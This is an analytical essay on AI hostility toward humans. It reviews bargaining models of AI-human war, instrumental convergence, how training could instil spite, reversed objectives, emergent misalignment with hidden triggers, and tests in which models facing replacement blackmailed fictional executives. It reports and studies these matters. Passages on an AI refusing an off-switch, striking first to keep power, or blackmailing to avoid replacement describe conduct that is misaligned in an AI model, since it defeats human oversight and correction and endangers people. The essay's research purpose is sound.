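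In this case, humans have the motive to attack first. The AI might anticipate this and attack before they do, which would be instrumental hostility even if it had no other reason to attack them. An AI can also be the one with the motive to attack first. If its developers are about to replace it with a stronger model, it may have more power now than it ever will again, and so have a reason to act soon.

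Goldstein gives three reasons to expect AIs to grow stronger quickly. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power, they sometimes acquire new abilities suddenly, and AIs may increasingly improve other AIs. The speed matters because, as he notes, Fearon found that rational agents may still be able to reach a bargain when power shifts gradually. A believable cap on AI capabilities would also weaken the motive for preventive war, because it would limit how much stronger the rising side could become.

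### Why an off-switch is hard to bargain over

Some deals change the balance of power. Suppose people offer an AI half the pot if it agrees to have an off-switch, which is more than the 0.4 it expects from war. Installing the switch would lower its chance of winning a later war from 50% to 5%, and the value it expects from war to 0.04. People could then cut its share from 0.5 to 0.05, and it would still do better to accept than to fight. An AI that foresees this has a reason to refuse the switch.

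Goldstein sees the same problem in a dispute over whether an AI may improve itself. Allowing a small improvement would give the AI slightly more power to demand further ones. He compares such disputes to conflicts over strategic territory like the Golan Heights, where whoever holds the high ground has an advantage in the next conflict.

Baliga and Sjöström name this problem after King Ethelred the Unready, who paid Danish invaders to leave England in peace. If wealth buys power, the payment makes the enemy more dangerous. They also suggest that a series of small deals may avoid war if power rises smoothly with wealth and both sides can at least keep short-term promises. An AI and its developers could perhaps trade small concessions in the same way, but an off-switch is hard to hand over in parts.

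### When nobody knows where to stop

If a war starts, both sides may want to limit it. Goldstein models this choice as a *stag hunt*, a game in which cooperation is best for everyone but risky for anyone who tries it alone. In the table, the AI's payoff comes first and the humans' second.

| | Humans fight a total war | Humans fight a limited war |
|---|---|---|
| **AI fights a total war** | 0.1, 0.1 | 0.3, 0 |
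| **AI fights a limited war** | 0, 0.3 | 0.4, 0.4 |

Both sides do best if they both fight a limited war, but a side that limits itself while the other doesn't gets nothing. With these payoffs, the AI should fight a limited war only if it thinks humans are at least 50% likely to do so too, and humans face the same choice.

People often solve such problems with *focal points*, solutions that stand out enough for each side to expect the other to choose them. In Goldstein's example, players must all silently pick the same number above zero, and they tend to pick 1. The economist Thomas Schelling argued that focal points also limit wars. Armies may stop at a river or a coastline, and they may avoid nuclear weapons because each side expects the other to avoid them.

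Many of these limits work because both sides have something similar to lose. An army may spare enemy cities so that the enemy will spare its own. But an AI may have no cities or civilians, and its data centres may be inside human cities. Biological weapons would threaten only the humans. Goldstein concludes that a war between AIs and humans could become total even if neither side wanted that. An AI that began by attacking a few operators to protect its power supply might therefore kill millions, even if it did not value killing for its own sake.

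Goldstein probably overstates how unfamiliar AIs would be with human conventions. Large language models learn from human writing, so they are likely to know about the Geneva Conventions and to recognise a coastline as an obvious place to stop. His stronger point is that the two sides have different things to lose. An AI can know that people expect armies to spare civilians but have no civilians of its own to protect.

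### What spite does to a deal

Goldstein's model does not include spite. The following extension adds it as an illustration, not a published result, and keeps his figures of a 50% chance of victory and 20% destruction. Each side subtracts *s* times the other side's share from its own, which gives the other side's welfare a weight of −s in the earlier formula.

If the AI gets a share x, the deal is worth x − s(1 − x) to it. War is worth 0.4 − 0.4s. The AI therefore accepts a deal only if

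x ≥ (0.4 + 0.6s) / (1 + s)

| s | Smallest share the AI accepts | Most that humans can keep if only the AI is spiteful | AI's possible shares if both sides are equally spiteful |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.40 to 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.47 to 0.53 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 only |
| 2 | 0.53 | 0.47 | none |
| 9 | 0.58 | 0.42 | none |

If only the AI is spiteful, there is always a deal, because its minimum demand stays below 0.6 however spiteful it is. A split that gives the AI 0.6 leaves humans with 0.4, which is what they could expect from war. This split hurts humans as much as a war would on average, and the AI also keeps the 0.2 that the war would have destroyed. But as the AI becomes more spiteful, humans gain less from peace, until they are barely better off than if they had fought.

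Spite is more dangerous when both sides have it. A deal exists only if the two sides' values of s, multiplied together, come to no more than 1, whatever the odds of victory and however destructive the war would be. If both sides have an s of 1, an equal split is the only deal left, and if both are above 1, there is none. Human attitudes therefore matter too. Goldstein notes that people may treat AIs as an out-group and want to see them suffer, and that politicians may be tempted to blame AIs for lost jobs.

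An AI that rejects an offer of 0.45 of the pot could have an s above one third, or it could have no spite and believe that its chance of victory is above 56%. An investigator would need to find out what the AI believes about its odds before drawing conclusions about its motives.

The illustration also assumes that the AI cares only about how much each side ends up with. An AI that valued the killing itself would gain something from war that it could not get from any division of resources. Suppose the AI has no spite about shares but values the deaths in a war at 0.25 of the pot. War is then worth 0.65 to the AI, and humans would rather fight than give it that much. Baliga and Sjöström exclude such cases from their survey. They point out that if no compromise is acceptable to both sides, war is not a failure to find a better outcome for both.

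### When one side is far stronger

The bargaining model is most useful when the two sides have roughly similar power. Suppose the AI has a 99% chance of winning and the war would destroy only 1% of the resources. There is still a bargaining range, but it leaves humans with between 1% and 2% of the resources. The AI would also gain so little from a deal that negotiating might not be worth the trouble. Goldstein compares this situation to people stepping on anthills, and doesn't apply the model to it.

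The model also requires each side to be able to act as a unit. Goldstein thinks AIs could do so as one system, as a group of copies, or through some form of government. But a deal with one AI may not bind another, and no single body can sign a treaty for all humans. In a crisis, an AI might reach an agreement with its developer while a foreign army prepares to destroy the AI's data centre.

### Whether almost any goal favours power

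All of this assumes that the AI has something to gain from power over people. Many writers on AI risk infer this from *instrumental convergence*, the idea that some instrumental goals, such as survival and acquiring resources, help achieve almost any terminal goal. If they are right, we don't need to know an AI's terminal goals to predict that it will seek power.

Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that this inference conflates several claims. Even if power is useful for many goals, agents with those goals may not seek it. Thorstad would find more money useful, but he wouldn't rob a bank to get it, even if he could get away with it. And an agent that does seek power may not seek enough to permanently disempower humanity. Gallow similarly points out that trying to become a billionaire may not be worthwhile, because the time it would take and the risk of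 failure may outweigh the benefits.

Gallow tests the idea by imagining a superintelligent agent with randomly chosen desires. Such an agent tends to prefer options that leave less to chance, options that lead to more choices later, and, in many decisions, options that preserve its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources, and calls the convergence thesis "mostly false".

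Gallow gives a counterexample to the idea that the preference for later choices implies self-preservation. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette, which offers the same choice again if the agent survives. Because playing can lead to many more choices, an agent with random desires is more likely to play. A bias towards having choices also doesn't clearly favour killing humans. Humans might threaten the agent's future, but a world with other decision-makers may also give the agent more decisions to make. Even if the biases did make extermination more likely than some alternative, it could still be very unlikely.

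*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends a limited version of the convergence thesis. It treats one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about everything the other does, and more. An agent with random goals is more likely than not to choose the more powerful position. If the extra power would help it towards any goal whatever, the agent is practically certain to choose that position.

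But in most real choices, each option opens some possibilities and closes others. Suppose there are four possible outcomes. An agent can either rule out one of them and leave the other three equally likely, or raise the chance of one to a half and leave the others at one sixth each. An agent that dreads one outcome and is happy with the rest should rule out the bad one. An agent that wants only one outcome should make that one more likely. Neither option gives more power in general, so we can't predict the choice without knowing something about the agent's goals. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can avoid this problem.

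Some writers rely instead on a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which implies that under most ways of assigning rewards, an agent will tend to avoid being shut down. Shutdown is a single state with no way out, so more of the possible reward assignments put the best outcome somewhere else. Thorstad objects that the result depends on how we count states. Suppose we replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. By the same reasoning, most agents should want to go there. If that seems absurd, counting states is a poor way to predict behaviour. Thorstad also points out that even a proof that AIs avoid shutdown wouldn't show that they would disempower humanity to do so.

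The goals of a real AI aren't random either, because its developers train it. Thorstad considers this reassuring, and reports that GPT-4o refused when he asked whether it would give every living person tumours to cure cancer faster. A model's answer to a hypothetical question is weak evidence of what it would do if it had the power. But he is right that the argument requires information about how training shapes goals, which we can't get by counting all possible goals.

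The convergence argument is strongest for an AI that could win outright, and the bargaining model does not apply to an AI that strong. Tarsney expects nearly absolute power to tempt most agents that maximise expected value, unless they already have good prospects without it or would have to sacrifice a great deal to get it. He thinks the argument may have little predictive power in a world with many powerful actors, where seeking power is risky and closes off other options. The argument is therefore weakest for AIs whose power is close to ours.

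Even an AI that seeks power may not need to take it from people. Tarsney imagines a group of friends ordering a pizza. They all want the same toppings, but each would give way if anyone suggested something else. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order without taking any from the others. Power becomes a reason for conflict when the parties want different things and won't give way to each other.

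## How to check whether training could make an AI value harm itself

An AI could have all the reasons to attack people that the bargaining model allows for and still not value harm itself. A terminally hostile AI must place negative weight on people's welfare, and developers don't normally write such weights into an AI. They adjust the AI until it scores well in training. Several sets of preferences can lead to the same score, so a developer may reward good results and still get an AI whose goal is something else.

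Macé and colleagues describe four ways training could produce spite, a preference for frustrating what others want. An AI may gain from being known as spiteful, win contests by harming its rivals, copy spiteful people, or learn something useful that turns hostile in a new situation. A person could also make an AI hostile by designing it to be so or by reversing a benevolent objective.

### When a reputation for spite pays

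Two AIs in training divide ten points. One proposes a split in whole points, and if the other rejects it, both get nothing. A responder that cares only about its own points will accept a single point, so a proposer that knows this will offer only one.

If a spiteful responder puts a weight of −0.5 on the proposer's points, accepting three points is worth 3 − 0.5 × 7 = −0.5 to it, which is worse than the zero it gets by rejecting. Accepting four is worth 4 − 0.5 × 6 = 1, so the proposer has to offer four. The spiteful AI scores four times as many points as the ordinary one, and a training process that keeps the highest scorers will favour it, although nobody intended to reward spite.

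Macé and colleagues call this use of spite a commitment device. It works only if the proposer knows about the spite. A proposer who thinks the AI is an ordinary one will offer a single point, and the AI will reject it and score zero. In game-theoretic models of this process, selection doesn't favour wanting others to do well or badly when agents can't observe each other's preferences. The pressure toward spite should therefore be strongest where AIs can inspect each other or meet often enough to build a reputation.

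The AI in this example would be hostile to anyone it bargains with. But the same training could instead produce retributive spite, because an AI that only wanted to punish stingy offers could have earned the same four points. That AI would target only people who make such offers.

### When someone else's loss improves the score

In the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Cooperative AI Competitions Without Spiteful Incentives*, Caspar Oesterheld imagines a tournament in which players sometimes get the chance to lower an opponent's score by 100 points without being detected. A player gains nothing by doing this if the organisers reward points, but if they reward rank, it can be worth giving up a few points to do it. For example, an AI with 90 points that gives up 1 to cut a rival's score from 95 to 85 will finish ahead with 89.

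Oesterheld expects the incentive to weaken as the tournament grows, because a randomly chosen opponent is less likely to be a close rival. The incentive returns if only two players have a realistic chance of winning and they can recognise each other.

Relative scoring alone doesn't reward spite when the competitors can't affect each other. For example, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common way to train language models, compares several answers that the same model gives to the same question, and one answer can't sabotage another.

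Zero-sum games, in which one player's gain is always the other's loss, raise a different problem. *SPIRAL* (2025) trains language models to reason by having them play such games against themselves. If G is the AI's own score and H is its opponent's, then H = −G, and the earlier formula V = G + w × H becomes V = (1 − w) × G. An AI with any weight w below 1 will therefore make the same moves, whether it wishes its opponent well, is indifferent, or wishes it harm. The game doesn't force the weight below zero, but it also doesn't reveal or correct a negative weight.

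An AI that learned spite in training would direct it at whoever fills the role of rival. If it trained only against copies of itself, it would become hostile to people only if it also came to treat them as rivals. Training in which teams compete for scarce resources could instead produce spite toward specific groups.

Experiments with language models have produced clearer evidence of selfishness than of spite. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans rewarded a model for its own payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which a player gains by betraying a partner who cooperates. The model learned to betray its partner and then behaved more selfishly in other tasks. This suggests that the weight it gave to others' welfare moved closer to zero, whereas terminal hostility would require a negative weight.

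Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues (2025), in *neuralFOMO*, tested for envy by giving eight language models choices such as these:

| Option | Points for the model | Points for its peer |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 1 |
| C | 2 | −2 |
| D | −1 | −6 |

A model that cares only about its own points should choose A. A model should prefer B to A only if its weight on the peer's points is below −1/6. Some models did give up points to reduce a peer's advantage, while others maximised their own. But the models were also told whether they were ahead or behind, so some may have treated the task as a contest and tried to win it. Prompts alone can produce this kind of behaviour. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), models told to compete for survival exaggerated their own contributions and attacked their peers. A better test for a lasting preference would repeat the choice with no ranking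 and no mention of a competition.

### When the examples come from spiteful people

A customer-service AI might learn from transcripts of human negotiations. In many of them, a customer who feels cheated spends hours on a complaint that can't recover any money, just to get the seller into trouble. An AI that wants to hurt people who cheat would predict these customers well, and training could reinforce that preference. If it did, the AI would also learn whom to target, so examples of revenge would make it hostile to perceived wrongdoers, and examples of ethnic hatred would make it hostile to a particular group.

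An AI could also mistake a misunderstanding for spite. Macé and colleagues mention that human negotiators often overestimate how much their interests conflict. A negotiator may refuse a good offer because she wrongly believes that whatever helps the other side must hurt her. An AI that knows the offer is good for both sides, but doesn't realise she misunderstood it, might conclude that she dislikes the other side's gain.

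A model's values can change quickly when it learns from example answers. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) trained a small Llama model on real conversations between people and a chatbot. The average probability that the model would take a neutral position on immigration rose by 38 percentage points, and most of the change came in the first 9% of training. Training on a different dataset made the model more supportive of immigration instead.

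The share of hostile examples probably matters too. In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) mixed the opinions of two demographic groups in different proportions. When models answered without reasoning first, they favoured the majority opinion more strongly than the training data did. If training affects spite the way it affects survey opinions, which these experiments didn't test, many forgiving examples would outweigh a few vengeful ones. The danger would lie in situations where most of the examples are hostile, which might include stories about machines whose makers try to switch them off.

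### When a useful lesson turns hostile elsewhere

Suppose a developer trains trading AIs that cooperate because each threatens to punish any betrayal forever. The threat works so well that no AI betrays another. The AIs therefore never carry out the punishment during training, and one that would punish excessively gets the same score as one that would punish mildly. After release, such an AI could spend years trying to ruin a human supplier who missed one delivery.

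Macé and colleagues use a similar example to show how a model could become vengeful by generalising incorrectly. They add that a model may learn a simple wish to punish more easily than it learns to calculate when punishment is useful. Human revenge may have a comparable origin, since it plausibly evolved to deter attackers but can be far out of proportion to the offence.

The targets of such failures are hard to predict because they depend on which features of training the AI happened to learn from. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (2022), by the alignment researcher Evan Hubinger, describes an experiment in which an AI was trained to collect a gold coin that was always at the edge of the screen. The AI learned to go to the right instead. Similarly, an AI that has only protected a network from human intruders could learn to work against humans, even though its developer wanted it to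 prevent intrusions.

Researchers have found that training a language model on a narrow bad task can make it misbehave well beyond that task. The Center on Long-Term Risk, a British charity, now studies how spitefulness, sadism and punitiveness could emerge in such models.

### When a designer wants the harm

Someone malicious could deliberately train an AI to value harm. An employee who controls the training labels could mark the answer that does the most harm to an ethnic minority as the best one. A hacker who stole a finished model could retrain it in the same way. Either could target a group, a list of personal enemies, or everyone.

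An obedient AI controlled by a cruel ruler harms people because it values carrying out orders, so its hostility is instrumental and should end if the ruler changes his mind or loses control of it. A ruler who wanted the persecution to outlast him would have a reason to make the AI value persecution for its own sake and to protect that value against later correction. A developer who made an AI hostile by accident would want to correct it.

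A designer's attempt to give an AI cruel values might fail, but a flawed copy of those values could still be very dangerous. For example, an AI that misunderstood whom its designer hated might attack more people than the designer intended.

### When someone reverses the objective

An AI that can work out what helps people can also work out what harms them. In *The Dark Side of Ethical Robots*, Vanderelst and Winfield (2016) demonstrated this with two humanoid robots. One stood in for a human who had to choose between two buttons without knowing which was correct. The other, its assistant, knew the answer. About once a second, the assistant predicted the results of doing nothing, walking to either button, or pointing at either button, and assigned a value to each result.

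The researchers made the assistant competitive or aggressive by changing the single line of code that calculated this value.

| Version | What the robot valued | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful | The human's result | Pointed to the correct button if the human was heading for the wrong one |
| Competitive | Its own result | Went to the correct button, whatever the human did |
| Aggressive | The human's result, with a minus sign | Pointed to the wrong button if the human was heading for the correct one |

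The weight on the human's result was 1 for the helpful robot, 0 for the competitive one and −1 for the aggressive one. The aggressive robot never went to the correct button itself, so it harmed the human without gaining anything.

Vanderelst and Winfield made the change on purpose, but OpenAI once reversed an objective by accident. OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) and the accompanying paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019), both describe the incident. The researchers were using human ratings to train a language model to continue text in a positive tone when a code change flipped the sign of the reward. That alone would usually have produced gibberish, but the same bug also flipped the sign of a penalty that kept the model close to natural language. The model therefore stayed fluent while being trained to produce the text that people would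 rate lowest. Because the raters had been told to give sexually explicit text very low ratings, the model soon wrote nothing else, even when the opening was innocent. The researchers were asleep during training and discovered the problem only after it had finished.

That model wasn't hostile to anyone, because its objective concerned the tone of a text. Similarly, reversing the objective of an AI that makes paperclips would produce an AI that destroys paperclips. A reversal produces terminal hostility only if the original objective measured how well people fare or whether they get what they want. The risk is therefore greatest for developers who have come close to building an AI that cares about people.

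The forum post *Likelihood of hyperexistential catastrophe from a bug* asked whether an error like OpenAI's could lead a much more capable AI to cause something worse than death. Any test of the 2019 model would have exposed the bug at once. But a more capable AI might hide a reversed objective during testing, and the tests might miss a reversal that affected only rare situations.

Bad data could have a similar effect even if the code has no errors. Developers often train a language model with a *reward model*, a separate model that scores its answers. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) tested whether 1,000 pairs of answers from a single field, medicine or finance, could invert a reward model's judgements more generally. Reward models were far more vulnerable than language models trained on the same pairs. A developer who checks only the language model could therefore miss a fault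 in the reward model about to train it.

### How far early training fixes the final goal

A hostile preference that appears during training matters less if later training removes it. Hubinger distinguishes training with *high path dependence*, where similar runs can produce very different models depending on what each model learned along the way, from training with *low path dependence*, where similar runs reach much the same solution whatever happened early on.

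*How likely is deceptive alignment?* cites evidence for both high and low path dependence. Copies of a language model that researchers fine-tuned on the same data performed very differently on new tasks, which suggests high path dependence. The evidence for low path dependence includes models that learned arithmetic haphazardly for a long time before settling on the exact method. Hubinger leaned slightly towards low path dependence but noted that reality could lie in between.

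Macé and colleagues explain how path dependence affects the risk of spite. If path dependence is high, an AI may first pick up a rough motive, such as harming opponents in certain circumstances, which later becomes a goal. If the AI then understands how training works, it may behave well to keep that goal and act on it after release. Early exposure to spite would therefore be dangerous even if the final stage of training looked harmless. If path dependence is low, the outcome depends on the final objective and the kinds of solution that training tends to find. A brief period of hostile competition would do little lasting damage, but an objective that rewarded harm until the end of training could still produce spite.

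More recent experiments suggest that the answer depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues started with eleven versions of a language model whose political answers ranged from entirely Republican to almost entirely Democratic. A second round of training on example answers, balanced between the two parties' opinions, brought all of them close to neutral. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), which uses pairs of better and worse answers, left them near their original positions when the data were balanced. Some training sequences that included GRPO couldn't make certain versions neutral with any mixture of opinions. Bhatia and colleagues also found that standard preference training rarely changed the values a model had already learned, mainly because the better and worse answers expressed similar values. Preference training could change the model's values when the researchers made the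 paired answers differ in the values they expressed.

Two models can also look alike but respond differently to further training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (Lu, Tang and Cavallaro, 2026) compared two copies of a small model. One copy's initial training ended with safety-related text, and the other's with ordinary web text. After identical fine-tuning, the two copies refused harmful requests about equally often. Identical preference training then reduced the refusal rate by 24 percentage points in the first copy and 32 in the second. The first copy's advantage depended on the safety text coming last, and it almost disappeared when that text was a tiny fraction of all the text the model was trained on.

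These experiments measured opinions and refusals in models with at most 8 billion parameters. They show that a learned preference can persist through later training even when the model isn't trying to protect it. An AI that understood its training and wanted to keep a hostile goal could be harder to correct.

### Whether a hostile value would survive reflection

An AI might abandon a preference it acquired in training after reflecting on what it wants, as Ryan Greenblatt argues in Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*. Humans are prominent in training, so an AI might acquire preferences specifically about them, some of which could lead it to kill them. But Greenblatt thinks that, on reflection, an AI would probably endorse something less specific than a preference about the people alive now. He considers active motives to kill most people unlikely, but not impossible.

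The argument is most convincing for an accidental fixation. An AI that learned to beat human opponents might decide that it values winning, and lose interest in humans. But it might instead decide that it values the defeat of any agent, human or not, and this more general preference could be more dangerous. Retributive spite, such as a wish to harm anyone who breaks an agreement, isn't aimed at particular people, so an AI would have no reason to drop it for being too specific.

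Macé and colleagues, by contrast, expect agents to protect their preferences. An AI that wants people to suffer would use that preference to judge whether to give it up, and would see that giving it up leads to less suffering. That would give the AI a reason to keep the preference, even if rationality doesn't require it to keep its goals.

The two arguments seem to apply at different stages. An AI with conflicting motives has to resolve the conflict, and a tendency to preserve its preferences doesn't determine which one wins. A weak hostile impulse left over from training could easily lose to the AI's other goals. But once the AI has settled on hostility, it has a reason to stay hostile. Greenblatt's argument therefore offers little reassurance if a designer made cruelty the AI's main goal.

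Some evidence suggests that values can persist when models revise themselves. *When LLMs Modify Themselves* (2026) reports 54 experiments in which six models repeatedly changed their own instructions. The models stated honesty, clarity and curiosity among their values from the start and kept them, in some cases through more than 100 changes. No model adopted a value aimed at harm. But these models had already been trained to be helpful, and the study recorded their stated values, not their behavior. If stated values reflect real ones, a model that started out hostile might also stay hostile as it revised itself.

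### What to look for in a training setup

A single warning sign in this checklist is a reason to test the AI for spite, but it doesn't prove that the AI is spiteful. Several signs together are more worrying, particularly if the AI trained against human opponents and nothing later in training contradicts what it learned from them.

| What to check | Raises concern | Lowers concern |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | The developer ranks agents that can lower each other's scores | Agents earn points for their own results, or can't affect their rivals |
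| Visibility | Agents can see each other's preferences and gain by seeming vengeful | Agents can't tell who is spiteful |
| Opponents | The AI mostly faces humans, or one recognisable group, as enemies | It also gains from cooperating with the same people |
| Human examples | Most examples of some situation show revenge or group hatred | Most examples of that situation show restraint |
| Punishment | Agents threaten harsh punishments that they never carry out in training | Offences do occur, and excessive punishment lowers the score |
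| Access | One person can change the labels or the reward code unnoticed | Other people review every change |
| Direction of the objective | The objective measures human welfare, and nobody checks outputs during training | Staff test it on outcomes they know to be good or bad, and can stop the run |
| Later training | Preference training follows, but its better and worse answers are equally hostile | Later examples directly contradict the hostile ones, before the AI can game its training |

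## How to read hostile behaviour in existing AI systems

Some language models have behaved in ways that look hostile. A few have suggested murder to users or written that AIs should enslave humans. In tests, others have blackmailed fictional executives who were about to replace them. In February 2026, an AI agent (a language model that can use software and act without a person approving each step) published a personal attack on a programmer who had rejected its code.

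The most hostile statements are mainly evidence about terminal hostility, because the models gained nothing by making them. The models that resorted to blackmail had something to lose, so their behaviour mainly tells us about instrumental hostility. It is easy to read too much into both, because a model can write as a villainous character would without having that character's goals.

### Models that turn hostile after narrow training

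*Emergent misalignment* is broad harmful behaviour that appears after training on a narrow bad task. In *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026) trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding requests, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and didn't mention it. The model then wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time. It also praised Nazi ideology, wrote that AIs should enslave humans, and gave harmful or illegal advice in response to innocent questions. For example, one such model suggested a hitman to a user who complained about their husband.

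The researchers measured the effect by asking the model eight open-ended questions, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, and having another model score the answers for harm. GPT-4o never gave misaligned answers before the training, but did so 20% of the time afterward. The newer GPT-4.1 gave them about 50% of the time after the training.

In the control experiments, models didn't become hostile when trained on secure code, or on the same insecure code when the user had explicitly asked for it, for example to teach a security class. The flaws in the code therefore can't be the whole cause of the hostility. Betley and colleagues suspect that the model picks up on the intent behind the examples. An assistant that inserts a security flaw without telling the user looks malicious, and a model trained to imitate it may learn to be malicious too.

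Training a model on nothing but number sequences can also have this effect. The researchers told a model to be "evil and misaligned" while it continued number sequences, then deleted that instruction and trained GPT-4o on the sequences it had produced. These often included numbers with ugly associations, such as 666 and 911. The retrained GPT-4o gave misaligned answers, most often when a question's format resembled the training examples.

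The advice about the hitman gained the model nothing, which is what we would expect from terminal hostility. However, an agent that values harm should also seek it out, and these models didn't do so consistently. Models trained on insecure code usually still refused when users openly asked for help causing harm. A model that only wanted to frustrate its users might also refuse, but one that wanted people to get hurt would have reason to help. Betley and colleagues describe the behaviour as "non-goal-directed".

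The model also didn't have to sacrifice anything to give hostile answers to the eight questions, since a harmful sentence takes it no more effort to write than a kind one. The answers therefore can't show whether it would give up anything to hurt someone. It might place a small negative weight on people's welfare, or no stable weight at all.

### Hostile traits that come as a set

A *persona* is a set of correlated traits that a language model can adopt. The Center on Long-Term Risk suggests that models learn personas from the text they are first trained on, and that later training on one trait can bring out the others. In fiction, a character who secretly sabotages a stranger's work is likely to be cruel in other ways. A model trained to secretly sabotage work might therefore become cruel in other ways too.

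Researchers have found some support for this inside the models. Betley and colleagues describe follow-up work that identified a "toxic persona" feature, a pattern of internal activity that training on insecure code strengthens and that then becomes active on questions unrelated to code. Other researchers raised or lowered emergent misalignment by adding or subtracting *persona vectors*, directions in a model's internal activity that correspond to character traits. This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the trait and the behaviour changed with it.

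Emergent misalignment isn't evidence of a settled wish to harm people. In one follow-up experiment, it appeared only when at least 75% of the code examples were insecure. Further training on a fairly small number of harmless examples reduced it considerably, even when the examples came from a different field. A model protecting a hostile goal should have been harder to retrain.

A persona could still do real damage while it lasted, and a developer might not notice it. Betley and colleagues also trained models that gave misaligned answers only when the user's message contained a particular trigger, such as a certain word, so a developer running ordinary tests without the trigger would see nothing wrong.

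### What misaligned models say they want

Another approach is to ask the models about their aims. Vaugrante, Weckauff and Hagendorff (2026), in *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment*, trained three sizes of GPT-4.1 on either 800 wrong answers to trivia questions or 6,000 pieces of insecure code. They then asked questions such as what the models would pursue if nobody controlled them.

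Most of the published answers concern power. They include world domination, personal gain, self-preservation and an end to human oversight, all of which could serve many other goals. "To create chaos" and "Destroy all digital records" come closer to describing damage as an end in itself. None of the published answers lists human suffering or death as an aim, although one includes promoting fascism. But the researchers chose these examples, and they warn that many open-ended answers were ambiguous or random.

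They therefore switched to multiple-choice questions. In one, the model had to choose what it would prefer when harm was a possible side effect of its actions. The harmful option was "Accepting or increasing harm if it serves your goals". Choosing this option expresses a willingness to use harm as a means, but not a desire for harm for its own sake, so even a very high score on this question would be evidence of instrumental hostility at most.

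The table gives averages for the three sizes of model. The first column shows how harmful the worst of ten answers to each of 320 provocative prompts was, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (severely harmful). The second shows how often the model chose the harmful option on questions about harm.

| Training | Harm in its worst answers | Chose the harmful option |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the original | 0.07 | 0% |
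| Wrong trivia answers | 0.71 | 92% |
| Wrong trivia answers, then correct ones | 0.43 | 9% |
| Insecure code | 0.39 | 19% |
| Insecure code, then secure code | 0.24 | 5% |

The models' self-reports broadly matched their behaviour, with worse stated intentions in the more harmful models. But corrective training improved stated intentions more than behaviour. After correction, the smallest trivia model chose the harmful option only 3% of the time, while its worst answers still scored 0.60 for harm. A bad self-report may therefore be a useful warning, but a good one shouldn't reassure anyone.

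### Blackmail by models that face replacement

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has studied what it calls *agentic misalignment*, in which a model acting as an agent pursues its own aims against the people it works for. In one test, the model manages email for a fictional company. It reads that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, earlier models resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs, the rate for Claude Opus 4.

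This looks like instrumental hostility, since the threat might save the model from replacement. An experimenter can check this by leaving the affair in the emails and changing only the model's reason to use it. The table shows the behaviour we would expect from each of three possible motives.

| What the emails say | The model wants to achieve its assigned goal | The model wants to keep running | The model wants to hurt the executive |
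|---|---|---|---|
| A system with a different goal will replace it | Blackmail | Blackmail | Harm |
| A system with the same goal will replace it | No harm | Blackmail | Harm |
| It will stay but must pursue a different goal | Blackmail | No harm | Harm |
| It will stay and keep its goal | No harm | No harm | Harm |

A high rate of blackmail in the first row is compatible with all three motives. The second and third rows distinguish a model that protects its goal from one that protects itself, and the last row shows whether a model does harm when it has neither reason. The last row is therefore the first result to check in any such study. If a model does no harm there, its motive in the other rows was probably instrumental. If it does harm, it may be terminally hostile, or it may only be continuing the story the test suggests, since an email that reveals an affair strongly hints that blackmail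 comes next.

The form of the harm also helps show whether hostility is instrumental or terminal. A blackmailer has to keep the secret, because the threat no longer works once the secret is out, whereas someone who simply wanted the executive to suffer could email the secret to the whole company at once.

A model did this under unusual conditions. For Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories in which a character felt one of 171 emotions, and recorded the pattern of internal activity that went with each emotion. They then strengthened or weakened some of these patterns while an early, unreleased version of the model worked through blackmail scenarios.

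The model blackmailed in 22% of runs when the researchers did not alter its emotion patterns. Strengthening the pattern for desperation raised the rate, and strengthening the one for calm lowered it. Weakening the pattern for nervousness also raised the rate, as if the model had become less hesitant. Moderate anger had the same effect, but when the researchers made the anger very strong, the model told the entire company about the affair and so destroyed its own leverage.

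Desperation made the model more willing to use harm to save itself, which is instrumental hostility. Strong anger made it harm the executive in a way that could no longer help it, which is the closest any of these blackmail tests comes to harm for its own sake. The evidence is still weak, because the researchers induced the anger, and such a strong artificial signal may just have made the model worse at planning. The result shows that a model trained on human writing can be pushed into self-defeating retaliation, but not that it would retaliate this way unaided or that it feels anything.

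### Why newer models score better

Anthropic reports that no Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has blackmailed anyone in its blackmail evaluation. It considered two explanations for why earlier models did. Its training might have accidentally rewarded blackmail, or the models might have learned the behaviour from their initial training on text, and later training hadn't removed it. Anthropic now believes the second explanation is largely correct. At the time of Claude 4, nearly all of its alignment training was ordinary chat, which did little to prepare a model for having access to someone's email.

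The training that reduced misbehaviour also provides evidence about the motive. When Anthropic trained a model on examples that closely resembled the tests and in which the AI behaved well, misbehaviour only fell from 22% to 15%. It fell to 3% when the examples also included the AI's ethical reasoning. Anthropic got the same improvement from a small set of conversations in which the AI advised people about their ethical dilemmas and faced none itself. That would be surprising if the model had been pursuing a firm goal of its own. The result fits better with a model that had no settled idea of how an AI should act in such a situation and fell back on what it had read.

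### Whether stories about hostile AI make models hostile

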